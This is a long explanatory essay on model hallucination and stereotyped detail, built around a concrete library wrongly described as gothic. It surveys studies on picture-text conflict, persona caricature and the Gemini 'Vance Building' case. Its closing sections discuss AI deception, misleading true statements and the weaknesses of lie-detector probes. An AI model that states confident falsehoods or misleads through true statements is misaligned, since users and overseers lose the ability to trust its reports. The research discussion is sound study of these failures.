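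The researchers wanted to study how a picture changes the answer, so they selected cases in which it does. For each scene, they compared the best common-sense word without the picture with the best picture-based word when the picture was present, which favours the picture. They also dropped examples in which the picture-based word was already ahead without the picture. The result is therefore not an estimate of how often pictures override common sense in general.

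Each layer of these models has an attention block, which contains the attention heads, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately and is thought to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Their main finding was that attention blocks mostly favoured the word that matched the picture, while MLP blocks often favoured the common-sense word. The team then adjusted the attention of 40 selected heads in LLaVA-NeXT. Adjusting it in one direction raised the share of examples in which the model favoured the common-sense word from 27% to 74%, and adjusting it in the other lowered the share to 16%. The prompt and picture stayed the same, so both answers must have been available inside the model.

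The picture prevailed here and not in the counting tests because a sun in the sky is obvious at a glance, whereas a fifth leg is a small detail next to four ordinary ones. Also, several words can acceptably complete the sentence about the wolf, while a count is either right or wrong. Bare concrete covering a whole façade is more like the sun than the extra leg, so a model that has a photograph of the library will probably get the overall style right. It is more likely to go wrong on details such as the shape of the windows.

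Ordinary photographs can cause conflicts too. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach" accompanies a picture of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. A model may fill the gap with "volleyball", the word it would choose without the picture.

To find out where such errors arise, Fang and colleagues asked models whether soccer was being played, who was playing which game, and whether the women were playing volleyball. When a model kept its wrong guess from the text, it had usually recognised the right activity (64% to 93% of the time, depending on the model) and who was doing it (74% to 89%), but it rejected the wrong alternative only 16% to 30% of the time. When models used the picture to correct the guess, they rejected the wrong alternative 53% to 61% of the time.

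So a model could recognise the soccer and still accept the volleyball. But the right answer was always "yes" in the first two stages and "no" in the third, so a model that always said "yes" would pass the first two and fail the last. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because vision-language models tend to answer "yes". This tendency could explain the low scores in the third stage, but it doesn't readily explain why they were even lower when the model kept its wrong guess.

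Models that passed all three stages went on to complete the caption correctly 90% to 98% of the time. In this test, then, it was uncommon for a model to read the picture correctly and then disregard it. Accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower when the model had a very strong preference for the wrong word. Fang and colleagues measured this preference from the text alone:

p(wrong guess) / (p(wrong guess) + p(right word))

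They called it very strong at 0.99 or above. For "gothic" and "modern" in the toy distribution, it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or about 0.67. If a real model's learned association about libraries is that mild, a clear photograph should usually override it.

Fang and colleagues suggest that simple conflicts between words and pictures affect stronger models less. Other results on model size are mixed. In CounterCount, larger models did better in every family except Gemma 3, but Vo and colleagues found that larger models in two older families tended to do worse.

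### Facts supplied in words

Llama-2-7B-chat made many errors on MemoTrap, which uses altered proverbs, and NQ-Swap, which uses passages with a replaced name. Both tests use only text and put the required answer in the prompt, so neither poor vision nor a missing fact can explain these errors.

NQ-Swap could separate the explanations further. If stored knowledge is overriding the passage, swapping the names should cause more errors on questions the model can answer without the passage, because the model can only revert to the original name if it has learned that name. If errors are just as common on the other questions, the model may simply be poor at finding answers in a text.

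Neither test is quite like the library example, however. The ending of a proverb isn't a fact about the world. In NQ-Swap the passage is false, so a model that has learned the original name has some reason to discount the passage. It has no such reason when a user correctly writes that a library dates from 1968.

### Errors about facts the model has learned

Case (b) is harder to study because the prompt doesn't contain the fact, so researchers first have to establish that the model has learned it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked each of three models every general-knowledge question six times in a neutral format. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if all six were wrong, and they set aside the rest.

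This test is stricter than counting a single right answer as knowledge. One of the six answers was always the model's most probable one, so a model that guessed from the toy distribution would answer "gothic" at least once and could never pass the test for a modern library by luck.

The researchers then repeated the known questions with different wording around them. Even when told to be factual and precise and given an example, the models answered 4% to 12% of them incorrectly. When three wrong answers to other questions came first, they answered 11% to 24% incorrectly. Mistral-7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but after the instruction to be factual it answered "Pacific Ocean". Most deep-sea trenches are in the Pacific, so this error looks very much like calling a modern library gothic, although one example can't show that such errors usually favour the common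 case.

Simhi and colleagues added another instruction to be factual, "regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors about known facts, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors about missing ones. This fits the idea that a prompt can help a model retrieve a fact but can't supply one it lacks.

However, the way the questions were chosen made some difference likely. A fact counted as known because the model gave it reliably under another prompt, so almost any change of wording might have brought back some of the right answers. In the mildest condition, an instruction to be factual had led to the errors, and adding a very similar instruction corrected 17% to 34% of them. Changing the wording may therefore matter more than what the new wording says. Either way, the model had stored these facts but could not retrieve them reliably.

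A model can be certain of a wrong answer even when the right fact is available to it. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring, among other things, the probability the model gave to the first token of its answer. They chose the cut-off between certain and uncertain that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors about known facts fell on the certain side.

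These confident errors also tended to recur. The researchers used two settings, one with a child asking for help with a school project and the other with two students taking a test. Of the questions in one dataset that produced a confident error from Llama in at least one setting, 27% did so in both. The figure for randomly chosen errors was less than 4%, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance.

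We therefore can't tell from a model's confidence whether the fact was missing. A model that guessed from the toy distribution would give "gothic" a probability of only 40%. A probability of 95% would suggest that the model wasn't guessing this way, but it could mean either that the association had overridden the right style or that the model had learned the wrong one. Confidence also depends on post-training. For the base version of Mistral, about a fifth of the errors about known facts had a probability of at least 0.5, while for the instruction-tuned version about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9.

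#### Two failures inside the model

Errors from conflict and errors from missing knowledge may look the same in the output but differ inside the model. In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to distinguish correct answers, errors about facts the model knew and errors about facts it didn't. The classifiers did well above chance, so the internal activity behind the two kinds of error differs at least partly. *HACK* (2025) sorted errors in a similar way and tried to correct them by changing the internal activity directly, but this helped only slightly where the knowledge was missing.

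Some researchers describe the difference in terms of basins, which are sets of internal states that all lead to the same outcome. According to *Hallucination Basins* (2026), a model's internal states can collapse towards points that no longer depend on the context, and pushing them towards these points makes hallucination more likely. For the library, such a point would correspond to a gothic description whatever date the prompt gives. On this view, an overridden fact has its own basin but the model's state ends up in a different one, while a missing fact has no basin.

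*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) suggests that chance may also play a part. In its experiments, right and wrong answers to the same prompt started from the same internal state and separated at the first token the program picked at random. Once an answer had gone wrong, it tended to stay wrong. If the library's description works like this, the model could still have produced the right style until the program happened to pick "gothic".

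This seems to conflict with the finding by Ardoin and colleagues that a model's activity before the first word already predicts a confabulation. But they compared real things with invented ones, for which no right answer was available. A model that lacks the fact can be set to guess before it starts to write, while one that has learned the fact can still produce either of two answers at that point.

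### An experiment on buildings

Researchers could combine the methods of these studies to test the library error directly. They could take 100 modern university libraries and, for comparison, a set of gothic ones. They would first ask the model for each library's style six times in neutral wording, to separate the libraries whose style it knows from the rest. Then they would ask it for a full description of each building under several conditions.

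| Condition (modern libraries) | If the model lacks the fact and guesses | If the association overrides the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Name only, style known | Rarely gothic | Often gothic |
| Name only, style unknown | Often gothic | Often gothic |
| Date added | Gothic in about 8% of descriptions | Gothic in up to 38% |
| Date added, and "building" in place of "university library" | Little change | Far fewer gothic descriptions |

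The percentages are the invented ones from earlier, for a model that makes full use of the date and a model that almost ignores it. With 100 libraries, the sampling error would be about three points at 8% and five points at 38%, so even a small study could tell the two models apart. The first row tests for case (b), and the last two test for case (c). The second row can't distinguish between the explanations, which is a good reason not to rely on descriptions of obscure libraries.

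With photographs, researchers would also need to test whether the surroundings cause the error. They could show the model each modern library once alone and once with gothic neighbours in view, or use an image editor to replace a gothic façade with concrete and leave the surroundings unchanged. If the model called the building gothic mainly when its neighbours were visible, the error would come from the surroundings rather than from a gap in what the model had learned about the library.

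Running the experiment on OLMo would help because its training text is public. Researchers could count how often the text mentions each library's style, instead of inferring from the model's answers whether it had the chance to learn that style.

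## When a genre detail counts as an error in descriptive and creative writing

An experiment on real libraries is easy to score because each building either has pointed arches or doesn't. Many other requests are harder to score. Someone who asks for an atmospheric paragraph about a college library may be delighted to get gothic stone, and people disagree about whether a model that adds such details unasked has made a mistake.

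Some see adding genre details as an ordinary part of writing. A ten-word prompt can't specify the windows, the light and the furniture, so the writer has to supply them, and details that belong together make a text coherent. In *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination*, a blog post for the computing magazine CACM, the computer scientist Ted Selker writes that mistakes often come from the tone people ask for. On this view, a user who wants a vivid description has asked for some invention. But Selker compares the result to a friend's story at a bar, which a listener should check before passing it on.

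Others object that the expected details describe the category instead of the subject. The reader learns what college libraries are generally like, which they probably knew, and nothing about this one. The problem is worse when the details fit together, because a reader who sees arches alongside leaded windows has no reason to doubt either.

Each side is right about some requests. In most cases, a detail is an error if it contradicts the prompt, a source or facts about the world. If none of these determines the detail, it is a matter of taste.

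The first half of the test is close to standard definitions of hallucination, such as the one in *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024). But *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates output that conflicts with the source from output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose a user supplies a leaflet with the library's date and architect, and the model adds a skylight. Whether this is an error depends on the actual building. If the skylight exists, the model guessed right and made no error, though a careful editor would still cut the sentence until somebody had checked.

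### One building, three requests

Suppose that three users want a guidebook entry on the 1968 concrete library, a ghost story set in that library, and a ghost story set in a library that doesn't exist. The same details fare differently in each:

| Detail | Guidebook entry | Ghost story, real library | Ghost story, invented library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed arches | Error | Usually an error | Taste |
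| Wrong architect | Error | Usually an error | Taste |
| Dead librarian walking the stacks | Error, unless told as a legend | Requested | Requested |
| Cold draught in the reading room | Error if there isn't one | Taste | Taste |

The guidebook entry is the simple case, since visitors will compare it with the building.

A ghost story set in a real library can invent some details but not all of them. A user who names the library presumably wants readers to recognise it, so the story should keep the concrete façade, but nobody expects the draughts to be accurate. Adding gothic arches is usually an error, though a story can change a building on purpose, for example by having the concrete turn to gothic stone at midnight. If the prompt doesn't make clear how closely the user wants to follow the real building, the model can only guess or ask.

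In a story about an invented library, pointed arches are a matter of taste if the prompt leaves the style open. If the prompt specifies bare concrete and 1968, gothic stone is an error, even though there is no real building to check the story against. A detail is also an error if it contradicts an earlier part of the story, such as a gothic spire in the third paragraph after the first has described a flat concrete roof.

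The test misses some of what critics of stereotyped details object to. "Students bent over long tables in the hush" is probably true of the concrete library, but also of thousands of others. A guidebook entry made up of such sentences would be accurate but useless. Even if the gothic library is a matter of taste in fiction, critics can still call it a cliché. And if a model puts the same library in every story, which preference training may encourage, the fault is the repetition across stories rather than any single story.

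### What studies of buildings add

Magrill and colleagues collected 600 images that show how a picture of an invented building can still be wrong. Most of their prompts asked for "a building in the style of" something, which specified a style but no particular building. They used 30 prompts, 20 for styles and 10 for elements such as capitals and roofs, and each of the five generators produced four images per prompt. The two historians scored every image against written criteria, such as the requirement that an International Style building have no applied ornament.

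They accepted 42% of the images on average, ranging from 32% for Microsoft's generator to 52% for Google's Imagen 3, but the differences between generators were not statistically significant. Prompts that the researchers classed as common produced an average of 2.05 accurate images out of four, compared with 0.76 for rare prompts. Individual styles didn't always follow this pattern. High Gothic did well and French Rococo did badly, although both counted as common. Egyptian Revival did well although it counted as rare. The researchers judged rarity by how prominent each term is in architectural history, which may not match how often it appears in the training pictures.

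The images in a set also tended to be either all accurate or all inaccurate. In 31% of the sets all four were accurate, and in 42% none were. If each image had an independent 42% chance of being accurate, those figures would be about 3% and 11%. Some of the difference arises because some prompts are harder than others. Still, a user who gets a wrong picture and asks for three more will often get the same mistake again, and may take the agreement as confirmation.

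Excess ornament was a common fault, but by the test it is not always an error. Acanthus leaves on a Doric capital are an error because they break the rules of the order named in the prompt. The researchers noticed too many windows in a mansard roof even in an image they accepted, but that is closer to bad taste. They also criticised International Style buildings with extra floors, apparently modelled on Le Corbusier's two-storey Villa Savoye. An extra floor would be wrong in a picture of that villa, but the prompt asked only for the style, which doesn't limit the number of floors.

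Some of the images meant to show Gothic Revival, the largely nineteenth-century return to medieval forms, looked to them more like Flamboyant Gothic of the late fifteenth century, with large windows, pointed finials and abundant stone tracery. Real revival buildings have some of these features, but the generators rarely used them in moderation. Many universities built their gothic libraries during the revival or later, so a model could be right to call a library of 1890 gothic and still describe a medieval building.

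A text model can describe a category well but be unreliable about its members. In 2023, Ploennigs and Berger checked ChatGPT 3.5's answers about 30 architectural styles. Nearly all its descriptions were good, but the architects and example buildings it named were less reliable for styles that English sources cover poorly. The words it associated with the styles were also sensible. For example, "concrete" was characteristic only of Brutalism and two other modern styles. So a model that calls a concrete library gothic has probably still learned what the styles look like.

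Ploennigs and Berger also asked ChatGPT to confirm its own answers. It failed to confirm several architects it had invented, but it also often failed to confirm real architectural styles, answering yes less than a third of the time when asked whether Ancient Greek or Renaissance was one.

Models can also recognize the category of a site in a photograph but mistake it for another site in that category. *Tanawpamana* (2026), a test on heritage sites in the Philippines, found that broad features such as building style were usually enough to identify a site when the wrong options were from other categories. When they were from the same category, the model tended to choose a similar-looking site. In the text questions, it often attached a history or an official designation to the wrong place.

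Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether models work out a building's age from its appearance or recognise the building. Their dataset, YearGuessr, contains 55,546 photographs with construction dates, and uses Wikipedia page views as a measure of fame. Gemini 2.0 Flash dated 24% of the least-viewed buildings to within five years, against 58% of the most-viewed. An image-only model called ConvNeXt-B went the other way, from 17% to 13%, so famous buildings don't seem to be easier to date by eye. Gemini had most likely learned their dates. (The percentages fit a group of just 113 famous buildings, but a gap of 34 points is far too large to be chance.)

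Szu-Tu and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the models' reasoning, but for a guidebook, remembering the date of a famous building is what one wants. The risk is that somebody tests a model on a cathedral, gets the right date, and then trusts it on the concrete library. A photograph should help even with the library, because Gemini's average error for buildings from 1950 onwards was about 20 years, which would normally be small enough to place it in the twentieth century.

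### The Vance Building

In *LLM Hallucinations Are Still Absolutely Nuts*, the writer Freddie deBoer describes a case in which Google's Gemini invented a building at a real psychiatric hospital. A graduate student researching Connecticut Valley Hospital, where deBoer had been a patient about 20 years earlier, had used Gemini to fill some gaps. Gemini described a "Vance Building" where patients went for education and job training, with high ceilings, large windows and a collegiate atmosphere.

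According to deBoer, there is no such building, but a road called Vance Drive runs through the grounds, and he thinks the name came from there. Gemini called the building a "treatment mall", which is a real type of facility in psychiatric care. If he is right, the model combined a real name with a real type of facility to describe a building that doesn't exist, much as overshadowing can combine two true statements into a false one.

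The rest of the answer drew on the same stock of institutional detail, including a social club with a pool table and humid tunnels full of steam pipes and rumours of ghosts. DeBoer suspects that the tunnels come partly from urban legend and the film *Girl, Interrupted*. The answer also said that the canteen was "often" in the basement of one hall or in a central utility building, which, as deBoer points out, makes no sense for a specific facility. "Often" would make sense in a sentence about hospital canteens in general, and it is a rare case where the wording reflects the category instead of the particular place.

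The student wanted facts, so the building is an error. DeBoer worries more about the conclusions Gemini drew from it. Gemini claimed that staff used access to Vance to control behaviour, and that fear of losing it made patients anxious. A researcher could remove the building's name and keep the claim about how the hospital treats its patients, although that claim had no better basis. Other sentences, such as one describing life there as "liminal", are too vague for any fact to contradict. If the student had asked for a novel about an unnamed asylum, including the tunnels and the pool table would have been a matter of taste, though both details are rather clichéd.

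This is a single case that rests largely on deBoer's memory, as he acknowledges. He also allows that there may well be old tunnels under the hospital. He quotes the answers but not the student's prompts, so readers can't tell how much the prompts encouraged Gemini to make things up. The case also can't show whether Gemini lacked the facts or failed to use them. DeBoer notes that the public record about the hospital is immense, but little of it describes daily life on the wards.

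### People as members of a group

Researchers and companies also ask models to answer surveys as, say, a conservative or an 80-year-old, and the replies often reflect that person's group more than the question.

The test should also cover collections of replies. If a model invents one nonbinary person who talks about activism, nothing fixes that person's interests, so the detail can't be wrong. If it invents a hundred and all of them talk about activism, and the user wanted a realistic sample, the collection misrepresents the world even though no single reply does. Similarly, a hundred invented university libraries would give a false picture of real ones if they were all gothic, even though making any one of them gothic is a legitimate choice.

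Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed a way to measure this. They define a caricature by two properties: a reader can tell whom it depicts, and it exaggerates that person's or group's defining features. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 different personas, 100 for each combination of persona and topic. They also collected comments on each topic from an unspecified "person", and comments from each persona on no particular topic. With s as a text's average position on a scale running from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, the exaggeration score is

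(s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic).

Here s_topic is the position of the unspecified person's comments, and s_persona is the position of the persona's comments without a topic. A score of 0 means the text reads like anybody's comment on the topic, while a score of 1 means it reads as if the persona had been given no topic.

In the forum setting, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. When asked for a nonbinary person's comment on computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about identity. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, presumably because they leave more to fill in. The score doesn't detect every stereotype. For example, the "woman" persona scored low, even though GPT-4 had her praise a new vacuum cleaner when no topic was given.

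*Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities and concluded that the models misrepresent groups and portray their members as too alike. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that self-descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas varied less and contained more words that mark the writer as a member of the group.

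Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, put a number on the exaggeration by comparing four models with real survey answers. Their measure is

η² = variation between groups / total variation,

which is 0 if knowing someone's group tells us nothing about their answer and 1 if it tells us everything. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. That is an extreme example. Apart from one set of mostly unusable replies, the median excess over real people ranged from about 3 to 14 percentage points. Larger models did no better.

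Part of the excess could come from sensible guessing. Suppose 55% of one group trust banks and 45% of an equally large group do. The true η² is 0.01. A model that gives the most likely answer for each person would say that everyone in the first group trusts banks and nobody in the second does, which raises η² to 1. This is the same strategy as answering "gothic" for every library. Chen and colleagues also asked the models for a probability for each answer, which should avoid the problem, but the exaggeration remained, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the American survey it was slightly larger.

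They present their result as the opposite of the worry that models flatten groups, but a model can both erase the differences within groups and exaggerate the differences between them. Either change raises η².

#### More detail doesn't always help

A bare label can make a model exaggerate the differences between groups, and a fuller description can make it understate them. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) simulated survey respondents from several countries. They measured how far the countries' answers lay from the average of all countries, and divided this by the same figure for real people, so 100% means the simulated countries differed as much as the real ones. The results were between 184% and 501% when the prompt named only the country, and between 14% and 59% when it gave a detailed profile with personality, beliefs and lifestyle.

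The measure grows roughly with the square of the difference, so 400% means countries appear about twice as far apart as they really are. By the same rule, the detailed profiles left countries about 37% to 77% as far apart as they really are, so the models went from exaggerating the differences to understating them. By standard measures, the detailed profiles usually matched each country's real answers best, so those measures alone would have hidden the problem.

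Chae and colleagues suggest a likely reason, which is that their method drew personal details from a fixed list regardless of country, so an Indian and a German respondent were equally likely to be given any particular belief. Overshadowing may also have contributed, because the country makes up a smaller part of a longer prompt. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that simulated personalities come closer to human norms as profiles become both more detailed and more realistic. The two findings are consistent if details help when they belong to the subject, in which case three facts about the concrete library should help more than a page about campus life.

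Models seem to invent a little less when the facts contradict a stereotype. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often 12 models drew unfounded conclusions about users. The rate was 44.8% for users who fitted a stereotype and 37.0% for those who defied one, and all 12 models had a lower rate for the second group. In both groups, most of the unfounded conclusions were inventions other than stereotypes.

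### Changing one fact

Readers can look for stereotyped details by changing one fact in the prompt and seeing whether the description changes with it. *CoMPosT* uses a similar comparison with an unspecified person.

Here is an example with invented results. A user asks for a description of "the university library, built in bare concrete in 1968" and gets pointed arches, leaded windows and long reading tables. The user then changes only the date and material, to "built in stone in 1890". Because the program picks some words at random, one answer to each prompt proves little, so the user collects ten:

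| Detail | 1968, concrete | 1890, stone |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed arches | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Leaded windows | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Long reading tables | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The arches should be far rarer in the concrete library, but they appear almost as often, which suggests that they come from the phrase "university library" and not from the facts about this one. The relative rate, as used in the overshadowing studies, is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The leaded windows disappeared when they should have, so the model made some use of the date or the material. The leaded windows in the first answer must have been a fluke, since none of the ten new answers for 1968 had them. The tables didn't change either, but both kinds of library have them, so there is no reason they should.

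The user therefore has to choose a fact that ought to matter and decide beforehand which details it should affect. It also helps to change something that ought not to matter, such as the name of the chapel next door. If the arches appear or disappear when the name changes, an irrelevant word is affecting the description. Ten answers per prompt are enough to notice a large effect, but with counts like 6 and 7 out of ten, the true difference could easily be 30 percentage points.

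A description that changes with the prompt isn't necessarily accurate. The model might swap the stereotype of an old library for the stereotype of a concrete one, and describe harsh lighting and stained walls in a building that has neither. The survey studies found this kind of mistake when models reacted too strongly to a country or a political label. The check can show that a detail doesn't depend on the facts in the prompt, but only a photograph, a plan or a visit can show whether the detail is true.

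Someone who has the text but not the prompt can do a rougher check by swapping in another name. The high ceilings, pool table and haunted tunnels in Gemini's account of Connecticut Valley would fit another hospital just as well.

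## Is it lying? How confabulation differs from deception

A guide who tells visitors that a concrete library has gothic arches may be lying, bluffing or misremembering, and the visitors can't tell which from the sentence alone. People who study language models disagree about which of these best describes a model that writes the same sentence. They disagree partly about what the words mean and partly about what happens inside the model, which researchers can test.

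### What would make it a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) uses a definition of lying from philosophy. A speaker lies by saying something they believe is false, intending the listener to accept it as true.

The description of the library is therefore a lie only if the model believes the building is modern and writes "gothic" to make the reader think otherwise. In case (a), the model never learned the style, so it has no contrary belief to hide. In cases (b) and (c), the right fact is stored in the model or stated in the prompt, so the model may believe the building is modern. But if a common association overrides that fact, the model isn't writing "gothic" to mislead the reader.

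Whether a program can believe anything is disputed. As a practical substitute, Ren and colleagues treat an answer as a belief if a model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes the model towards another.

Other researchers define lying and deception differently. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses "lying" only for falsehoods that a model produces knowingly and to achieve some further objective. *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) leaves intent out. It calls an error deception if the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't express it, and hallucination if the knowledge is missing. By that standard, every error in case (b) is deception, including "Pacific Ocean" from a model that can place the Java Trench correctly when the question is worded differently. So a claim that a model "deceives" may not imply that it intended to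 mislead anyone.

A speaker can also deceive without lying. A brochure might say that the concrete library "stands among the college's gothic courts", which could be true and still lead readers to think the library is gothic. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably misled with statements that were not false. A detector that looks only for falsehoods could miss such statements.

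### The case for "bullshit"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a technical meaning in his essay *On Bullshit*. According to the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them. A bullshitter need not do either, and what he says may be true. He does misrepresent his "enterprise", because he talks as if he were trying to get things right when he doesn't care whether he does.

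Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that "bullshit" describes what language models do better than "lying" or "hallucinating". They reason that the programs cannot themselves be concerned with truth, although developers design them to produce text that looks like a sincere attempt at it. This fits the way a model writes. The same next-token procedure produces both "Gothic" and "modern", with no separate step that checks the building. They also favour the word for practical reasons, because they think it helps people predict the systems' behaviour better and that metaphors influence how policymakers and the public understand a new technology.

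One objection is that Frankfurt was writing about people. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that the concept doesn't fit a system that isn't an agent, and that the real danger is a program that simulates expertise without logical grounding. Frankfurt's bullshitter does try to deceive his audience about what he is doing, which requires an intention. Hicks and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a model could be a bullshitter and claim only that models clearly meet at least one of them. The claim that models are indifferent to truth is easier to defend, because indifference doesn't require an intention.

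It is less clear that models are indifferent to the truth, as the argument requires. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer a question about an invented person. A system whose output had no connection with the truth would do neither. Defenders of the argument could reply that the model only tracks how often things appear in text, which tends to coincide with the truth. But people also learn most of what they know about distant libraries from text, so by the same reasoning many honest guides would count as bullshitters.

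Hicks and colleagues apply the label to the models' overall activity, so a model that correctly described the library as modern would be bullshitting too. The label may describe the process fairly, but it can't explain why the model got this library wrong and another one right.

### The case for a clinical comparison

The medical term "confabulation" has the advantage of implying neither indifference to the truth nor a plan to deceive. A commenter on Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay about shameless guesses makes a good case for the term, quoting the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who define confabulation as "honest lying". A patient says something plainly false without knowing it, and may cling to it when confronted with the truth.

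The term covers more than memory. The same commenter mentions Gazzaniga's work in the 1970s with split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres could no longer exchange information normally. When the right hemisphere caused an action, the left made up a reason that fitted the situation. In a 2005 book, Hirstein argued that healthy people also confabulate whenever they give an answer instead of admitting they don't have one. A gothic description of an unfamiliar library resembles both cases because it fills a gap with something that fits.

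The comparison has limits. The patient believes the story, whereas a model that writes "gothic" may have given that word a probability of only 40%. Another commenter suggests that people confabulate because they need to make sense of their own past actions, and that a language model has no such need. Alexander considered a comparison with Wernicke's, a brain disorder that affects memory, in an earlier draft, but now thinks it is misleading because he can't see how training would encourage that kind of error.

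#### Kopelman's two types

*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 workshop paper, tries to quantify the comparison. It starts from Kopelman's 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. Kopelman distinguished spontaneous confabulation, which is confident, elaborate and internally coherent, from provoked confabulation, meaning shorter wrong answers to direct questions.

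The paper uses three measures in place of clinical observation:

- The entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest, stands for how confidently the model delivers an answer.
- An elaboration ratio stands for how much story surrounds the answer.
- The gap between the confidence the model reports and its actual confidence stands for failed self-monitoring.

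The study examined 200 answers to trivia questions from a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the model could reason before answering, it attempted every question and confabulated on 66% of them. The paper classed 29% of all answers as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. With reasoning switched off, the model refused to answer 69% of the questions. Its accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without, so a benchmark that counted only correct answers would have recorded an improvement and missed the increase in confabulation.

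The labels agreed reasonably well with hand labels for 50 examples (κ = 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But every trivia question is a direct question, so in one sense all of these confabulations were provoked, and the measures pick out a style of answer. If a user asked about the library's style, a one-word answer of "gothic" would look provoked, while a paragraph about tracery and leaded windows would look spontaneous, even if both came from the same guess. The study also tested only one very small model, and it doesn't show that the two styles have different causes, as they may in patients.

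### Does the model know that it is bluffing?

Alexander places hallucination between lying and honest error. He writes at Astral Codex Ten that he originally called his essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it. The model isn't hiding a better answer than its guess, because it doesn't have one. But he thinks it knows how poor the guess is, because features related to deception become active when it hallucinates. It therefore "fails an AI lie detector test".

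If this is right, the gothic library involves a sort of misrepresentation even in case (a). In the toy distribution, a guess of "gothic" has a 60% chance of being wrong. A person who knew those odds and wrote "The library is gothic" would be giving their best guess, but they would also be asserting something that was probably false, and the lack of a hedge would mislead the reader.

#### Where the claim comes from

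The essay doesn't name a study. Alexander made the same claim in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Road To Honest AI*, where he based it on work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on "representation engineering". The later essay may rest on the same work.

The method starts with pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the prompt tells the model to be honest or dishonest. The researchers record the model's internal activity in both versions and find a direction that separates them, much as others found a direction for familiar names. They then compute an honesty score by measuring how far the activity extends along that direction as the model writes each token, and they treat a low score as a sign of lying.

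In the earlier post, Alexander wrote that this score falls "whenever" models hallucinate, and concluded that they are lying. The researchers reported only that the detector picked up hallucinations as well as deliberate falsehoods and misleading statements, and they left a full evaluation to later work. The detector also gave a slight dishonesty signal when a model playing a student truthfully reported a grade of D-minus. The model had given the grades A, B, C and D probabilities of 11.3%, 11.6%, 37.3% and 39.8%. The researchers took this as a sign that the model might have lied, but the nearly even split between C and D could equally reflect uncertainty.

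#### What else sets off the detector

The post *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* describes an experiment with Mistral-7B that tested a detector of the same kind on a wider range of tasks. The detector reacted to hallucinations. For instance, over 143 questions of each type, it separated answers about real things, such as the ingredients of a Caesar salad, from answers about invented ones, such as a "Grinmoss Potion". The difference was smaller for questions that sounded less like fantasy, such as who wrote a book that doesn't exist.

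But the detector also reacted when the user had asked for fiction, and when the model was correctly writing code or solving simple problems. It barely reacted to a program that printed "hello world" ten times, but did react to one that printed "do as i say". Changing dollars to made-up "qubiots" in a subtraction problem was enough to make it react. Its author suggests that it detects when the model is doing something other than retrieving a fact.

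That would explain the signal during hallucinations without assuming that the model is aware of bluffing. A model has no fact to retrieve when it describes an unfamiliar library or writes a ghost story about an invented one. The detector would presumably react in both cases, though the ghost story misleads nobody. It might also react to an honest refusal, because it tended to fire on negative statements, including "I don't have personal preferences".

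In the same experiment, adding fiction labelled as honest to the training data stopped the detector from reacting to other fiction. But it still reacted to reasoning problems, so it had learned to ignore fiction without learning to recognize lying in general.

Later work explains how a detector can look accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the label "the model lied", if both instructions are equally common:

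agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest is how often the model lies when told to be honest, and d_deceptive is how often it lies when told to deceive. If these were 5% and 95%, the instruction would match whether the model lied 95% of the time, so a probe that had learned to recognise only the instruction would seem to be a 95% accurate lie detector. In one control, the researchers inserted answers that stated nothing relevant, so none could be a lie, and the probes could still tell the instructions apart. Such a probe has no obvious bearing on the gothic arches, because people asking about a library don't instruct the model to deceive.

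#### Separating lies from honest errors

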